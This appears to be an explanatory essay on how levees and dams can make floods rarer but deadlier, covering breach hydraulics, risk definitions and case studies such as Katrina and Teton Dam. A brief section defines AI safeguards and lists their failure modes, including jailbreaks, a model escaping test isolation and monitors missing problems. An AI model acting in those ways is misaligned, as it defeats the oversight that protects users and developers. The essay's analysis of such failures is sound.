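# Protection that makes failure worse: levees, dams and AI safeguards

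## What levees, dams and AI safeguards do, and what counts as a worse failure

A levee is an embankment or wall beside a river or coast that keeps water off land that would otherwise flood. A dam is a barrier across a river that holds water back in a reservoir. Both make floods rarer for the people who live near them, but when one fails, the flood is sometimes worse than the same storm would have caused without it. Such protection can therefore make harm less likely but more severe. Engineers have studied this pattern in levees and dams for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on protections they call safeguards. Whether any of these share the pattern is a newer and less settled question.

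### Levees and dams

Most levees are long banks of earth that run along a river. The American Society of Civil Engineers reports in the Infrastructure Report Card's *Levees* (2025) that 23 million Americans and $2 trillion of property are behind levees, and that the average American levee is 61 years old. A levee keeps water out only up to the height of its crest. A dam stores water, and its operators release it through outlets and over a spillway, a channel that carries high water past the dam without damaging it. A design event is the largest flood or other load, such as an earthquake, that engineers build a levee or dam to withstand. A beyond-design event is larger or different in kind.

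Overtopping is the flow of water over the crest of a levee or dam. A breach is the loss of a section of the structure, which lets water pour through the gap. Overtopping does not always cause a breach. According to the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation's *Flood Overtopping Failure of Dams and Levees*, some dams and levees have survived more than a foot of water over the crest, while others failed quickly. A breach can also occur without overtopping. The bureau cites a 1985 count in which overtopping caused 34% of dam failures, foundation defects 30%, and seepage and piping (water moving through the structure and carrying soil away) 28%.

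The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds much of the country's flood protection, lists four ways for the land behind a levee to flood in its *Flood Risk General Information*:

- Breach before overtopping. The levee gives way while the river is still below the crest, in a flood that it should have held. Seepage is a common culprit.
- Overtopping with breach. The river rises over the crest, and the water running down the far side erodes the bank until a section goes. The Corps, in its *Levee Portfolio Report* (2018), found this to be the most common driver of risk, present in over 40% of its levees, against 17% for seepage.
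- Malfunction of a component. Someone leaves a gate open where a pipe or railway passes through the levee, or the pumps that drain rainwater from the land behind it stop. The bank itself may be perfectly sound.
- Overtopping without breach. Water comes over the top and the levee survives.

Dam engineers use the same four categories but add a case to the last, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019). A dam working as designed can still release enough water through its spillway to flood the land downstream.

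### The "100-year" flood

Hydrologists describe a flood's size by its annual exceedance probability, the chance that a flood at least that large will come in any one year. They estimate it from the highest flow a river gauge records each year, as the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A "100-year flood" has a 1% annual exceedance probability. Because the name suggests that such floods come on a regular schedule, USGS scientists are moving to "1-percent flood", according to *floods recurrence intervals and 100 year floods*. On the Danube at Passau, Germany, the gaps between 100-year floods from 1501 to 2013 ranged from 37 to 192 years, according to the article *100-year flood*.

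A "100-year levee" is one that should keep out the 1% flood. The threshold matters because the Federal Emergency Management Agency uses it to accredit levees when drawing U.S. flood insurance maps. Accreditation covers very little else. *USACE Process for the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Levee System Evaluation* (2010), a Corps circular that has since expired, limited the Corps's finding on a levee to the 1% flood.

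Over the thirty years of a typical mortgage, a 1% chance each year adds up. The chance that a given year passes without a flood above the 1% level is 0.99. The chance that thirty years in a row do is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, about 0.74. So the chance of at least one larger flood is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The chance of at least one flood with an average interval of T years occurring in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For a flood with a 1% annual chance, that is 63% over a century. (Vogel, a researcher quoted in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, put it at 64%.) In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' levee portfolio, the annual chance of a flood reaching the top of the levee ranges from 50% to less than 0.02%. For most levees it is 0.5% or lower, and at 0.5% the chance over thirty years is 14%.

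The 26% figure assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's flood has no bearing on the next. The civil engineers' report card casts some doubt on the first assumption, because the engineers who built the older levees used data that don't reflect the heavier rain of recent decades. The figure is also the chance that the river exceeds the flood the levee should keep out, not the chance that the levee breaches. The levee may have height to spare or survive the overflow, but it may also fail in a smaller flood.

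### AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harm from an AI system, which here mostly means a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, such as for help making a weapon. It fails when a user finds a wording, often called a jailbreak, that gets the model to help anyway. A filter is separate software that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It fails when it lets a harmful exchange through. Under restricted access, a developer gives a capable model only to customers it has checked. This fails when someone steals an account or the model itself, or when a checked customer misuses the model. Isolation during tests means running a model on computers that its developers have cut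 off from outside systems. It fails when the model reaches those systems and acts on them. Monitoring means that people or software watch what a model does so that someone can step in. It fails when nobody notices a problem in time.

### Risk, residual risk and loss given failure

In everyday speech, "risk" means a probability, and some engineers use it that way too. The Corps admitted in its 2010 circular that many of its documents with "risk" in the title dealt only with probability or uncertainty. An older definition, from the nuclear-industry consultants Kaplan and Garrick in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), suits this subject better. They argued that analyzing risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and its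 consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

Many analysts instead multiply probability by consequence to get the expected harm per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents this product as a narrower measure than the triplets, and the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines define risk this way. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a thousand deaths has the same product as one certain death each year, and nobody would treat the two alike. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. The distinction matters for protections that can fail badly, because in a product a fall in one number can hide a rise in the other.

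They also offered a looser formula, risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, which shows that more safeguards can shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. Unlike the triplets, this formula can't represent a safeguard that changes what happens when it fails.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once a protection is in place, including the risk that the protection fails. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it is a new set of triplets (scenario, likelihood and consequence) for the world with the levee in it. In a 2019 question-and-answer session, *Incorporating Life Safety in FRM Planning Studies* (FRM is flood risk management), Corps staff told planners that residual risk is the total flood risk, and so includes floods that overtop a levee without breaking it as well as floods that break through.

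Loss given failure is how much harm follows if the protection fails, apart from how likely the failure is. Where there is only one way to fail, it is simply the x in that line of the list. With several, it is an average over the failure scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

loss given failure = (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + …).

Suppose a hypothetical levee has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a breach before overtopping, which would kill 200 people, and a 4-in-1,000 chance of overtopping with breach, which would kill 100. The expected toll from failure is 0.6 deaths a year, and the loss given failure is 0.6 ÷ 0.005, or 120 deaths. If engineers strengthen the levee and halve both probabilities, the expected toll falls to 0.3 deaths a year, but the loss given failure stays at 120.

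No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by adding a category for everything the analyst has not thought of, with its own probability. They held that an analyst can estimate that probability from evidence, beginning with the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, but the consequence of an event that nobody has imagined is harder to specify.

### Three meanings of "worse"

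Someone who says a levee made a disaster worse may have any of three questions in mind. Did the levee's failure do more harm than the same flood would have done without a levee? Does the levee lower the average harm over many years? Did people and property move in behind it, so that more was exposed when it failed?

Corps staff use a small teaching example that helps distinguish these. *Life Safety Risk Assessments in FRM Planning Studies* (Morrill-Winter, Lutz and Applegate, 2020) compares a river with no levee, the same river with a bypass (a channel that diverts floodwater), and the river with a levee. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real place.

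| | Average deaths per year | Deaths in the flood if the levee breaches | Deaths in the flood with no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 4 | – | 60 |
| Bypass | 2 | – | 30 |
| Levee | 1 | 75 | 5 |

In the same flood, 75 people die if the levee breaches and 60 die if there is no levee, so the breached levee adds 15 deaths. That figure is easy to confuse with the difference of 70 between the 75 deaths in a breach and the 5 when the levee holds, which measures how much of the loss came from the failure. The Corps calls this incremental risk.

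Over many years, the levee averages one death a year, against four for the bare river. It can do better on average and still do worse when it breaches because it usually holds. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the deaths come from floods of one size. Four deaths a year at 60 deaths a flood means a flood about every fifteen years. For the levee to bring the average down to one death a year, that flood must kill 15 people on average. With 75 deaths when the levee breaches and 5 when it holds, this happens if it breaches in one flood out of seven. It would have to breach in nearly four floods out of five before it did worse on average than the bare river. The bypass complicates the choice because it saves fewer lives than the levee over the years but never has a flood worse than 30 deaths in the table, which the yearly average doesn't show.

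The table leaves out the growth of the town. Exposure is the people, property or systems that would be in the way if a protection failed. It can rise once a levee makes land seem safe to build on, which is known as the levee effect. The Bureau of Reclamation warns its analysts that a risk estimate describes one point in time, and that the consequences of a failure may change as development spreads into the area that would flood. If the town behind the example's levee grew to four times its size and deaths grew in proportion, a breach would kill 300 people. The average would return to four deaths a year, the same as for the original town with no levee.

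How much deadlier that breach is than having no levee depends on how large the town would have been without one. If the town would have stayed small, the same flood would have killed 60 people, so the breach, with 300 deaths, is five times as deadly. If the town would have grown just as large on the open floodplain, the flood would have killed 240, so the breach is a quarter deadlier, the same proportion as before the town grew.

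## How a levee breach makes a flood deeper, faster and longer

On a river without levees, floodwater rises on the land about as fast as it rises in the river. If the river has left its banks and is rising 5 cm an hour, a field beside it takes twenty hours to go under a metre of water. A levee keeps the land behind it dry while the river continues to rise, sometimes to several metres above the land. If a section of the levee then gives way, water that would otherwise have taken most of a day to arrive can cover the land in minutes.

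Some breach floods are deeper than an ordinary flood as well as faster. Water pours through a gap only until the levels on the two sides match, and without levees the river would have spread over the land up to its own level anyway. A breach therefore makes the flood deeper only if the river stands higher than it would have without levees, or if the land behind them has sunk. Both happen, and levees cause a good part of each. After the river falls, the levees can also make the flood last longer by keeping the water from draining away.

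### Flow through a gap

Engineers treat a gap in a levee as a weir, a sill that water pours over. In metres and seconds, the flow is

Q = 1.7 b h^1.5

where Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, b is the width of the gap, and h is the height of the river's surface above the base of the gap.

The formula comes from a short piece of physics. Water speeds up and gets shallower as it crosses a broad, flat sill. In theory it settles at a depth of two-thirds of h, which is the depth that lets the most water through, and moves there at a speed of √(g × depth), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Depth times speed gives the flow over each metre of sill:

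(2/3 h) × √(g × 2/3 h) = (2/3)^1.5 × √g × h^1.5 ≈ 1.7 h^1.5

An online calculator for engineers, *Discharge over a broad-crested weir*, uses the constant 1.7. TU Delft's course notes on *Overflow* give 0.54 × √(g h³), or 1.69 h^1.5, for water running over the crest of a levee. The 0.54 comes from experiments and can vary with the shape of the crest. Real water loses some energy to friction and moves unevenly, so engineers correct the theory with a measured coefficient, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Basic Concepts Related to Flowing Water and Measurement*. In laboratory tests, somewhat less water flowed through breaches in model levees than the standard weir formula predicts, because the gaps were rough and irregular. The constant 1.7 is therefore probably a little high for a real breach.

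A breach 100 m wide, with the river 3 m above its base, lets through 1.7 × 100 × 3^1.5, or about 880 cubic metres of water a second. At that rate, the million cubic metres needed to cover a square kilometre of land 1 m deep would arrive in about 19 minutes. If the same 100 m of levee were still standing, with water running over it 10 cm deep, the flow would be 5.4 cubic metres a second, and the same land would take about 52 hours to flood to that depth.

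| 100 m or 200 m of levee | Height of water above the base or crest | Flow (m³ per second) | Time to put 1 m on 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m overtopped, no breach | 0.1 m | 5.4 | 52 hours |
| 100 m breach | 3 m | 880 | 19 minutes |
| 200 m breach | 3 m | 1,770 | 9 minutes |
| 100 m breach, river 1 m higher | 4 m | 1,360 | 12 minutes |

Doubling the width of the gap doubles the flow. Doubling the height of the water above the bottom of the gap multiplies the flow by about 2.8, because flow rises with height to the power of 1.5. This is why a breach lets through so much more water than overtopping, and why anything that raises the river relative to the land matters.

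The calculation does not include the fall in flow as the water levels even out. If the land is flat and level with the base of the gap, the pool begins to slow the flow when it is about 2 m deep, two-thirds of the way to the river's level. In the example, reaching that depth takes about 38 minutes, and the last metre takes roughly another half hour, longer than it would at full flow. The river also drops near a large gap, so assuming a constant river level overestimates the flow.

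How quickly the water deepens depends as much on the land as on the gap. *Breaching and flood scenarios*, from the same TU Delft course, gives the basic equation for a flooded basin as dh/dt = Q/A, where h now means the depth of water on the land and A is the flooded area. Roads, railways and old dikes can divide the land into compartments, and smaller compartments fill sooner. If a railway embankment confined the water in the example to a quarter of a square kilometre, the water would be a metre deep in under five minutes.

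Overtopping floods land slowly only when the overtopped stretch is short. Water flowing 10 cm deep over 16 km of crest carries as much water as the 100 m breach. *Overview of Hurricane Katrina and Its Aftermath* (2006), by the Independent Levee Investigation Team, a group of engineers led by the University of California, Berkeley, reports overtopping on this scale in New Orleans in 2005. Hurricane Katrina's storm surge, a rise of the sea pushed by wind, overtopped nearly 11 miles (18 km) of one levee.

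### How a breach starts and widens

A breach can start on the outside of a levee or inside it. When water overtops a levee, it speeds up as it runs down the landward slope. By weir theory, water 10 cm deep on the crest is already moving at about 0.8 m a second. According to the TU Delft notes, sand begins to erode at 0.2 m a second and clay at 0.5, so the slope starts to wear away unless turf or armour protects it.

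In a seepage failure, water flowing through or under the bank carries off soil and widens its path into a pipe. As the pipe widens, more water flows through it and erodes it faster. Eventually the roof of the pipe collapses, and the breach then develops much as it does after overtopping, according to *A guide to breach prediction* (West, Morris and Hassan, 2018), a manual written mainly for dams.

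Slope failure is more abrupt. Prolonged high water soaks a levee and raises the pressure of the water between the soil grains, which weakens the soil until a slab of the bank slides away. Shaking from an earthquake can have a similar effect. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a breach can also start when a barge or a mass of ice gouges the bank, an animal burrows through it, or the wind blows down a tree and its roots leave a hole.

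Once water is running through a low point, the breach enlarges itself. Suppose the 10 cm overflow cuts a notch 1 m deep in the crest. The river now stands 1.1 m above the base of the notch, and each metre of the notch's width carries about 36 times as much water as before, which cuts it deeper still. The TU Delft notes describe the engineer Visser's model of this process for sand dikes. The overflow first steepens the landward slope, then erodes back through the bank, and then lowers the crest. After that, the river's flow widens and deepens the gap. Growth slows as water rises on the landward side, and it stops when the levels on both sides match.

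The levee's material largely determines how fast a breach develops. Sand and gravel wear away grain by grain over the whole surface. Clay erodes in steps, as the water undercuts a small cliff that retreats toward the river. A breach through clay usually takes longer to reach its peak flow. In both kinds of levee, blocks of soil fall from the sides of the gap and widen it.

Two levees east of New Orleans allow a natural comparison of how different soils erode. The surge overtopped nearly 11 miles of the outer levee, which the Corps had built largely from sandy soil dredged out of the shipping channel beside it. Many sections were also 2 to 4 feet below the planned height, because the Corps was still waiting for money to finish the levee. The surge tore through it between about 6 and 7 a.m., before the water peaked, then crossed miles of swamp and ran over a second, lower levee of compacted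 clay. Water poured over much of the clay levee's length but eroded it very little. The clay levee was still far too low to save the houses behind it from a surge that its builders had expected the outer levee to absorb.

*Regional Data-Driven Modeling of Levee Failure Due to Overtopping* (Azhar, Vahedifard and AghaKouchak) uses a statistical model that Vahedifard and four other researchers fitted to 185 cases in which water ran over a Corps levee. The model estimates the chance of a breach from who built the levee, how well it resists erosion, how deep and how long the overflow was, and how long the river had stood against the levee beforehand. The table shows the model's estimates for a locally built levee that the river overtops by less than 15 cm, after less than three days of high water.

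| Resistance to erosion | Overtopped for less than 6 hours | Overtopped for more than 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 94% |
| Moderate | 31% | 74% |
| High | 5% | 24% |

The equation classified about 81% of cases correctly when tested on data not used to fit it. The 185 cases are spread over so many combinations that some percentages must rest on very few levees, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But their ordering fits what happened east of New Orleans. Azhar and colleagues also cite a Corps count of about 500 levee systems that had overflowed, of which about 100 breached. Engineers can make a breach less likely by designing a levee to withstand overflow.

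The final width of a breach is hard to predict. According to the TU Delft notes, it ranges from 10 or 20 m up to 150 or 200 m in loose material. In a widely used Dutch formula, the width grows with the logarithm of time, fast at first and then ever more slowly, and the leading factor is 100 for sand and 35 for clay. The logarithm has no physical explanation, according to the notes, and the formula is highly uncertain. Predictions for dams can also be far off. West and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the simple equations for dams could miss the time a breach takes to form by a factor of about ten.

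### Why the flow is most violent near the gap

The harm moving water does depends on its depth and speed combined. A common measure is depth times velocity (DV), in square metres per second. For the 3 m breach, the theoretical flow in the gap is about 2 m deep and moves at 4.4 m/s, a DV of nearly 9.

If 880 cubic metres of water a second fans out from the gap in a half-circle over flat ground, the DV at a distance r is the flow divided by the length of the arc it crosses, or Q/(πr). That is 2.8 at 100 m, 0.6 at 500 m and 0.3 at a kilometre. Real ground isn't flat, and a street or ditch can carry fast water much farther, but DV generally falls steeply near the gap.

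The jet of water can also dig a hole where the levee stood, and on weak soil the hole may be deeper than the levee was tall. At the larger of two breaches beside New Orleans's Lower Ninth Ward, water rushing in from the canal took most of the nearest houses off their foundations and carried them away, often in pieces. A large barge also came through the gap.

The best figures for the decline with distance come from Teton Dam in Idaho, which failed in 1976 and released far more water than a levee breach normally does. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019), the highest DV was about 150 m² per second in the canyon 2.5 miles below the dam, 17 at Sugar City (12.3 miles below the dam) and about 3 at Rexburg, three miles farther on. Floodwater stays deep and fast for much longer in a valley than on open ground, because the valley walls keep it from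 spreading.

### Levees that raise the river

Without levees, a river in flood spreads over the floodplain, the low land on either side, where the water moves slowly. Levees confine the same flow to a narrower channel, so it has to run deeper or faster, and usually does both. For wide, shallow flow over ground of a given slope and roughness, the depth needed to carry a given flood is proportional to the river's width raised to the power −3/5. Halving the width therefore makes the water about 1.5 times as deep, so a flood that covered a 2 km strip to a depth of 2 m would be about 3 m deep between levees 1 km apart. The increase is smaller on most real rivers, because the main channel often carries much of the flow already, but levees still make the water deeper.

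Floodplains also hold water back. If levees close off 50 square kilometres that would have taken in 1 m of water over a day, the river has to carry those 50 million cubic metres past the next town instead, which adds about 580 cubic metres a second to its flow that day. So a levee can protect one place and raise the flood somewhere else. On a smaller scale, the Corps warns that piling sandbags on a levee during a flood may push water onto neighbours.

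In New Orleans in 2005, levees confined water that came from the sea instead of a river. They line both sides of the shipping channel that leads into the city from the east. Katrina's surge entered the channel through a V-shaped funnel, and the Independent Levee Investigation Team found that this produced a raised surge that ran west to the Industrial Canal, which separates the Lower Ninth Ward from downtown. There the water turned north and south and ran over many stretches of levee and floodwall, mostly by no more than 1 to 2 feet, and several of them broke. Wind was also driving the surge, so confinement explains only part of its height.

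The walls of an unfinished canal in the same city held. Levees and floodwalls lined nearly five miles of the Orleans Canal, but builders had left out about 200 feet at its southern end. As the lake at the northern end rose, water ran out through the gap into the city, which kept the level in the canal lower. Two similar canals nearby, at 17th Street and London Avenue, had no such gap, and three sections of their walls gave way although the water never reached the top. Other differences between the canals may account for some of the different outcomes, and water from the gap flooded part of the city.

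River beds can also rise between levees. In a flood, a river that carries a lot of sediment normally drops much of it across its floodplain, but between levees it drops the sediment in a narrower strip. The bed builds up and raises the flood level, people raise the levees in response, and eventually the river may run above the land beside it. In the flow example, raising the river from 3 m to 4 m above the base of the breach sends 54% more water through the same gap.

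The Kosi, the best-known recent case, carries a heavy load of Himalayan sediment from Nepal into the Indian state of Bihar. By 2008 the sediment had raised the riverbed between the embankments above much of the plain outside them. That August the river broke through the eastern embankment in Nepal, though it was carrying far less water than the embankment was designed to hold. Most of the river then left its channel and ran through Bihar along older, lower courses, across land that had been dry for decades. Poor maintenance was partly to blame for the breach, but the river didn't return to its channel after the flood because the bed there was so high.

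### Land that sinks behind levees

Sediment builds up the river's bed but no longer reaches the land behind the levee. Soft delta land settles under its own weight. In a natural delta, fresh mud from floods and tides makes up for the settling, but an embankment keeps that mud out, and drainage makes the soil settle faster.

In the 1960s, Bangladesh's government began to build dikes around inhabited coastal islands to protect rice fields from tidal flooding. It has built 139 of these embanked areas, called polders, with about 6,000 km of dikes in all, according to *Doomed to drown* (Rogers and Overeem). In *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges-Brahmaputra tidal delta*, Auerbach, Goodbred and colleagues (2015) found that embanked islands in the southwest had lost 1.0 to 1.5 m of elevation, while the neighboring Sundarbans mangrove forest had stayed comparatively stable.

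The neighbouring forest makes an unusually good comparison because it lies in the same delta and faces the same sea. The embankments' blocking of sediment accounts for only part of the loss. Auerbach and colleagues also blame faster soil compaction, the clearing of the islands' forest, and an increase in tidal range across the region.

When Cyclone Aila broke the embankments of several islands in 2009, the floodwater was 1.0 to 1.5 m deeper than it would have been on the original surface, because the land had lost that much height. Much of the land now lay below high tide, so after the storm the tide kept coming in through the gaps. It flooded large areas for up to two years, until people had repaired the embankments.

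The flood also undid some of the damage, because tides brought in tens of centimetres of sediment through the gaps, as much as the land would normally receive in decades. Many areas still lie well below the average high tide, but Auerbach and colleagues conclude that controlled breaches of the embankments might rebuild the land.

The Lower Ninth Ward of New Orleans was also low-lying, with ground 3 to 6 feet below sea level in 2005. The breaches there opened at about 7:45 a.m., some 45 minutes before the water in the canal peaked, so the neighbourhood filled while the surge was still rising. Floodwater reached as much as 10 to 12 feet above sea level, so in the worst places it was about 13 to 18 feet (4 to 5.5 m) deep, above the tops of many single-storey houses. Water standing at sea level would have been only 3 to 6 feet (1 to 2 m) deep on the same ground.

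### Water that stays behind the levee

How long a flood lasts depends partly on how deep the breach is. Three breaches opened on the downtown side of the Industrial Canal, and all of them stopped letting water in as the surge fell, because some point on the way into the city stood above sea level. An early breach on the canal eroded and widened, but it supplied less than 5% of the water that eventually entered the downtown basin. Most of the water came through the three drainage canal breaches, which cut well below sea level and kept filling the city after the storm had passed.

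After a breach, a levee that encloses land on all sides traps the floodwater. The Dutch describe one such polder, the Bommelerwaard, as a "hot tub" because a breach anywhere would fill it from end to end. On open ground, the water would drain back into the river as its level fell, but inside the levee it stays until someone pumps it out or cuts an opening.

Most of the flooded parts of New Orleans stayed under water for two to three weeks, until crews had closed the breaches and pumped the basins dry. In St. Bernard Parish, where the flood peaked about 12 feet above sea level, the water was still at about 5 feet four days later, long after the surge had gone. Crews cut notches in several levees to let the water drain by gravity, which works wherever the water inside is higher than the water outside. Ground below sea level has to be pumped out, and a large flood can disable the pumps.

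Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, had the same problem in May 2024, when Lake Guaíba rose past the city's flood defences. Some of the water came in through failed gates and pumping stations. With most of the pumps out of service, some low-lying districts stayed flooded for weeks after the lake began to fall.

### When a breach is no worse than open flooding

Many breaches do no more harm than the river would have done without a levee. If the river stands only half a metre above the base of a 100 m gap, the flow is about 60 cubic metres a second, a fifteenth of the flow in the 3 m example. If the land behind the levee is level with the base, the water there can't get deeper than half a metre. Low levees around farmland often fail this way, and the result resembles an ordinary flood except right beside the gap.

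Slow overflow without a breach is milder still if it is brief. Overtopping along the Industrial Canal typically lasted several hours or less at any one spot. If water flowed 10 cm deep over the 100 m of crest in the example for three hours, it would cover a square kilometre to a depth of about 6 cm.

A breach can also come too late to make a flood much worse. If rain or overflow has already filled the land behind the levee, the water there is nearly as high as the river when the levee breaks, so there is little height difference to drive water through the gap. If the breach opens near the end of a flood, the river may fall below the base of the gap before much water has passed. The land may then end up with less water than it would have had with no levee.

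On sloping ground, water drains toward the low end instead of ponding near the gap, so the high end may get only a shallow, passing flood while the low end fills. On a large, slow river that stays high for weeks, open land and leveed land would both fill to the river's level, and a breach changes mainly the first few hours. Those hours can still be decisive for people who live beside the gap, because even the half-metre breach sends water through at nearly 2 m a second.

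## Why breach floods kill more people

A flood's death toll depends mostly on how violent the water is and how many people are still there when it arrives. A breach can increase both. American dam engineers measure the water's violence as depth times velocity (DV). They use the warning time, which is the time between a usable warning and the water's arrival, to estimate how many people will have left.

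According to the Bureau of Reclamation, dozens of floods each year kill nobody, including some from breached dams and levees. In the cases where its engineers have calculated a death rate, the rate ranges from zero to more than 90%.

### From a flood to a death rate

The bureau's method for estimating deaths rests on 60 past dam failures and other floods. These supply 79 data points, since a flood that struck several towns can supply several. Each point links the DV and the warning time at some place with the share of people who died there, and the bureau has drawn curves through them. To use the curves, an analyst works through these steps:

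1. Choose a way for the dam to fail and a time of day, because floods at night have killed more people.
2. Run a computer model of the flood to get its depth, speed and arrival time at each town.
3. Count the people who live in its path, usually from the census.
4. Estimate when someone will notice the failure and decide to warn people, and how long each town will then have.
5. Take a range of death rates from the curves for that DV and warning time, and multiply it by the number of people.

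In a hypothetical town of 2,000 people, a fatality rate of 1% to 3% would mean 20 to 60 deaths. The bureau tells analysts to report a range like this because every step involves considerable uncertainty.

The death rate is the share of people in the flood's path before the evacuation who died, so a warning lowers it by getting people out. The Army Corps of Engineers' LifeSim simulation tracks people as they leave and applies its death rates only to those the water catches. The two kinds of rate can differ widely. When Baldwin Hills Dam in Los Angeles failed in 1963, 16,500 people were at risk and five died, or 0.03%. The bureau thinks at least 1,000 people were still in the flood zone, so the rate among them was at most 0.5%.

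DV matters largely because high values can destroy buildings. According to the bureau, most houses risk major damage or collapse once DV exceeds a threshold somewhere between 7 and 15 m² per second. In the earlier example of a 100 m breach, DV reached that range only in or near the gap, so few houses would collapse except right beside the levee. Farther away, depth is the greater danger because deep water floats cars, covers roads and makes it impossible to leave on foot.

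The table gives some of the bureau's cases, with DV in square metres per second.

| Place and failure | Highest DV | Warning before the failure | Share of people at risk who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerhouse No. 2, St. Francis Dam, 1928 | 275 | None | Over 90% |
| Construction camp, St. Francis Dam, 1928 | Not given | None | 56% |
| Tanneryville, Laurel Run Dam, 1977 | Unknown | None | 27% |
| Wilford, Teton Dam, 1976 | Not given | 30 to 60 minutes | 1% |
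| Rexburg, Teton Dam, 1976 | 3 | 30 to 60 minutes | 0.02% |
| Los Angeles, Baldwin Hills Dam, 1963 | 14 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 0.03% |
| Bloomington, Quail Creek Dike, 1989 | 3 | Several hours | 0 |

The size of a reservoir is a poor guide to how many people die when its dam fails. Laurel Run Dam, in Pennsylvania, held only about 555,000 cubic metres of water when heavy rain overtopped it. It failed at 2:35 a.m., while most people in the valley below were asleep, and killed 41 of roughly 150. Baldwin Hills held over 1.5 times as much water and had a hundred times as many people below it. But it failed on a sunny Saturday afternoon, nearly two hours after officials had decided to evacuate, and police had gone from door to door.

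### St. Francis and Teton

The St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles, which was concrete and 57 m high, failed all at once at about midnight on 12 March 1928, when weak rock under one end slid. Nobody had issued a warning. The dam keeper, who lived in the valley below, died with his family.

About five minutes later the water reached a powerhouse 1.4 miles down the canyon, where it was about 37 m deep. Twenty-eight workers lived there with their families, and three people survived. Farther down, 18.5 miles from the dam, 150 men were asleep in tents beside the river. The flood front moved at about 18 miles an hour near the dam and slowed downstream, so it must have taken an hour or more to reach them. That was probably long enough to get out of the valley bottom, but an attempt to warn the camp failed. A night watchman noticed the flood and tried to wake the men, but it was too late for most of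 them, and 84 died. The county sheriff's office did not hear about the failure until 1:20 a.m.

In all, about 420 of some 3,000 people at risk died, or 14%. Other counts run to more than 600, which would be 20%.

Teton Dam, an earth dam 93 m high, failed on Saturday 5 June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. It released more than six times as much water as St. Francis, but signs of failure appeared hours beforehand. Muddy water was running out beside the dam shortly after 7 a.m., a large leak opened at about 10:30, and the top collapsed at 11:57. People at the dam watched this happen, and officials ordered an evacuation 30 minutes to an hour before the breach had fully opened. Local radio broadcast from the site. Most people in the valley belonged to the Mormon Church, whose leaders helped spread the warning and organise the evacuation.

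More than 30,000 people left, and 11 died. Six drowned, three had heart attacks, and two died of gunshot wounds, one of them accidental. Some of the dead had reached safety and then gone back for their belongings.

Eleven deaths among 30,000 people at Teton is less than 0.04%, so the death rate at St. Francis was nearly 400 times as high. Warning explains only part of the gap. Wilford, the nearest town below Teton, was more than 8 miles away, which gave its people another half hour after the dam broke, while families at St. Francis lived within a mile and a half. But the flood was still violent enough at Wilford to kill many people. It swept away 120 of the town's 154 homes, yet only about 1% of the residents died.

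Warnings spread more slowly at night, but a dam can fail in the dark without killing anyone, as Quail Creek Dike in Utah did just after midnight on New Year's Day 1989. Its owners had been fighting a leak there for 12 hours, and emergency managers had already evacuated 1,500 people.

Warning time therefore depends partly on how a dam fails. A concrete dam can break in an instant, while an earth dam often leaks for hours first. A leak helps only if someone sees it, recognises the danger and reports it, and if officials then order an evacuation in time. The bureau has found that officials are sometimes reluctant to give that order, partly because they worry about losing public trust if the dam holds.

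People may also disbelieve the warning because they judge the danger by ordinary floods they remember, which are a poor guide to a flood from a failed dam. When the Machhu II dam in India failed in 1979, killing as many as 10,000 people, some residents had refused to leave because their homes stood above the highest flood they had ever seen.

### New Orleans in 2005

People who live behind a levee may be close to the breach, with no valley in between. The flooding of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina is the main source of data on how they die. In *Loss of Life Caused by the Flooding of New Orleans After Hurricane Katrina*, Jonkman, Maaskant, Boyd and colleagues (2009) analysed 771 deaths with a known recovery location. They attributed 518 to the direct effects of the flood, mostly drowning. The other third died outside the flooded area, or in hospitals and shelters within it where conditions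 had deteriorated.

About 1% of the people exposed to the flood died, but the rate was far higher near the large breaches. In the Lower Ninth Ward, beside two of them, it was 5 to 7%, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's account of the study. The 1% average includes that neighbourhood, so the rate in the rest of the flooded area must have been below 1%.

Deaths were also more common where the water was deep. Jonkman and colleagues fitted a curve of the death rate against depth and compared it with curves from earlier floods. They found no significant effect from how quickly the water rose, although similar research in Europe had found one. This is a little surprising, because a breach can quickly fill the land behind it. The water may have risen fastest where it was also deepest and most violent, in which case 518 deaths would be too few to separate the effects.

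About 60% of the dead were over 65, and fewer than 1% were aged ten or under. Earlier research by Jonkman and Kelman had found that in smaller river floods, men were more likely to die and the elderly were not at special risk. The bureau's explanation is that men take unnecessary risks in a small flood, whereas surviving a large one depends more on endurance.

The 2009 study used preliminary data. *Fatalities Due to Hurricane Katrina's Impacts in Louisiana* (Boyd, 2011), a doctoral dissertation by one of the study's four authors, lists 1,575 victims and estimates that 600 to 700 of them died from direct exposure to the flood. The 2009 study therefore probably left out 80 to 180 such deaths. By Boyd's rough estimate, 250 to 350 people drowned. About 250 others reached an attic, a roof or some other high place, but died later from dehydration, chronic illness or a lack of treatment. DV does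 not account for those deaths, which depend on how long the water stays and how soon rescuers come.

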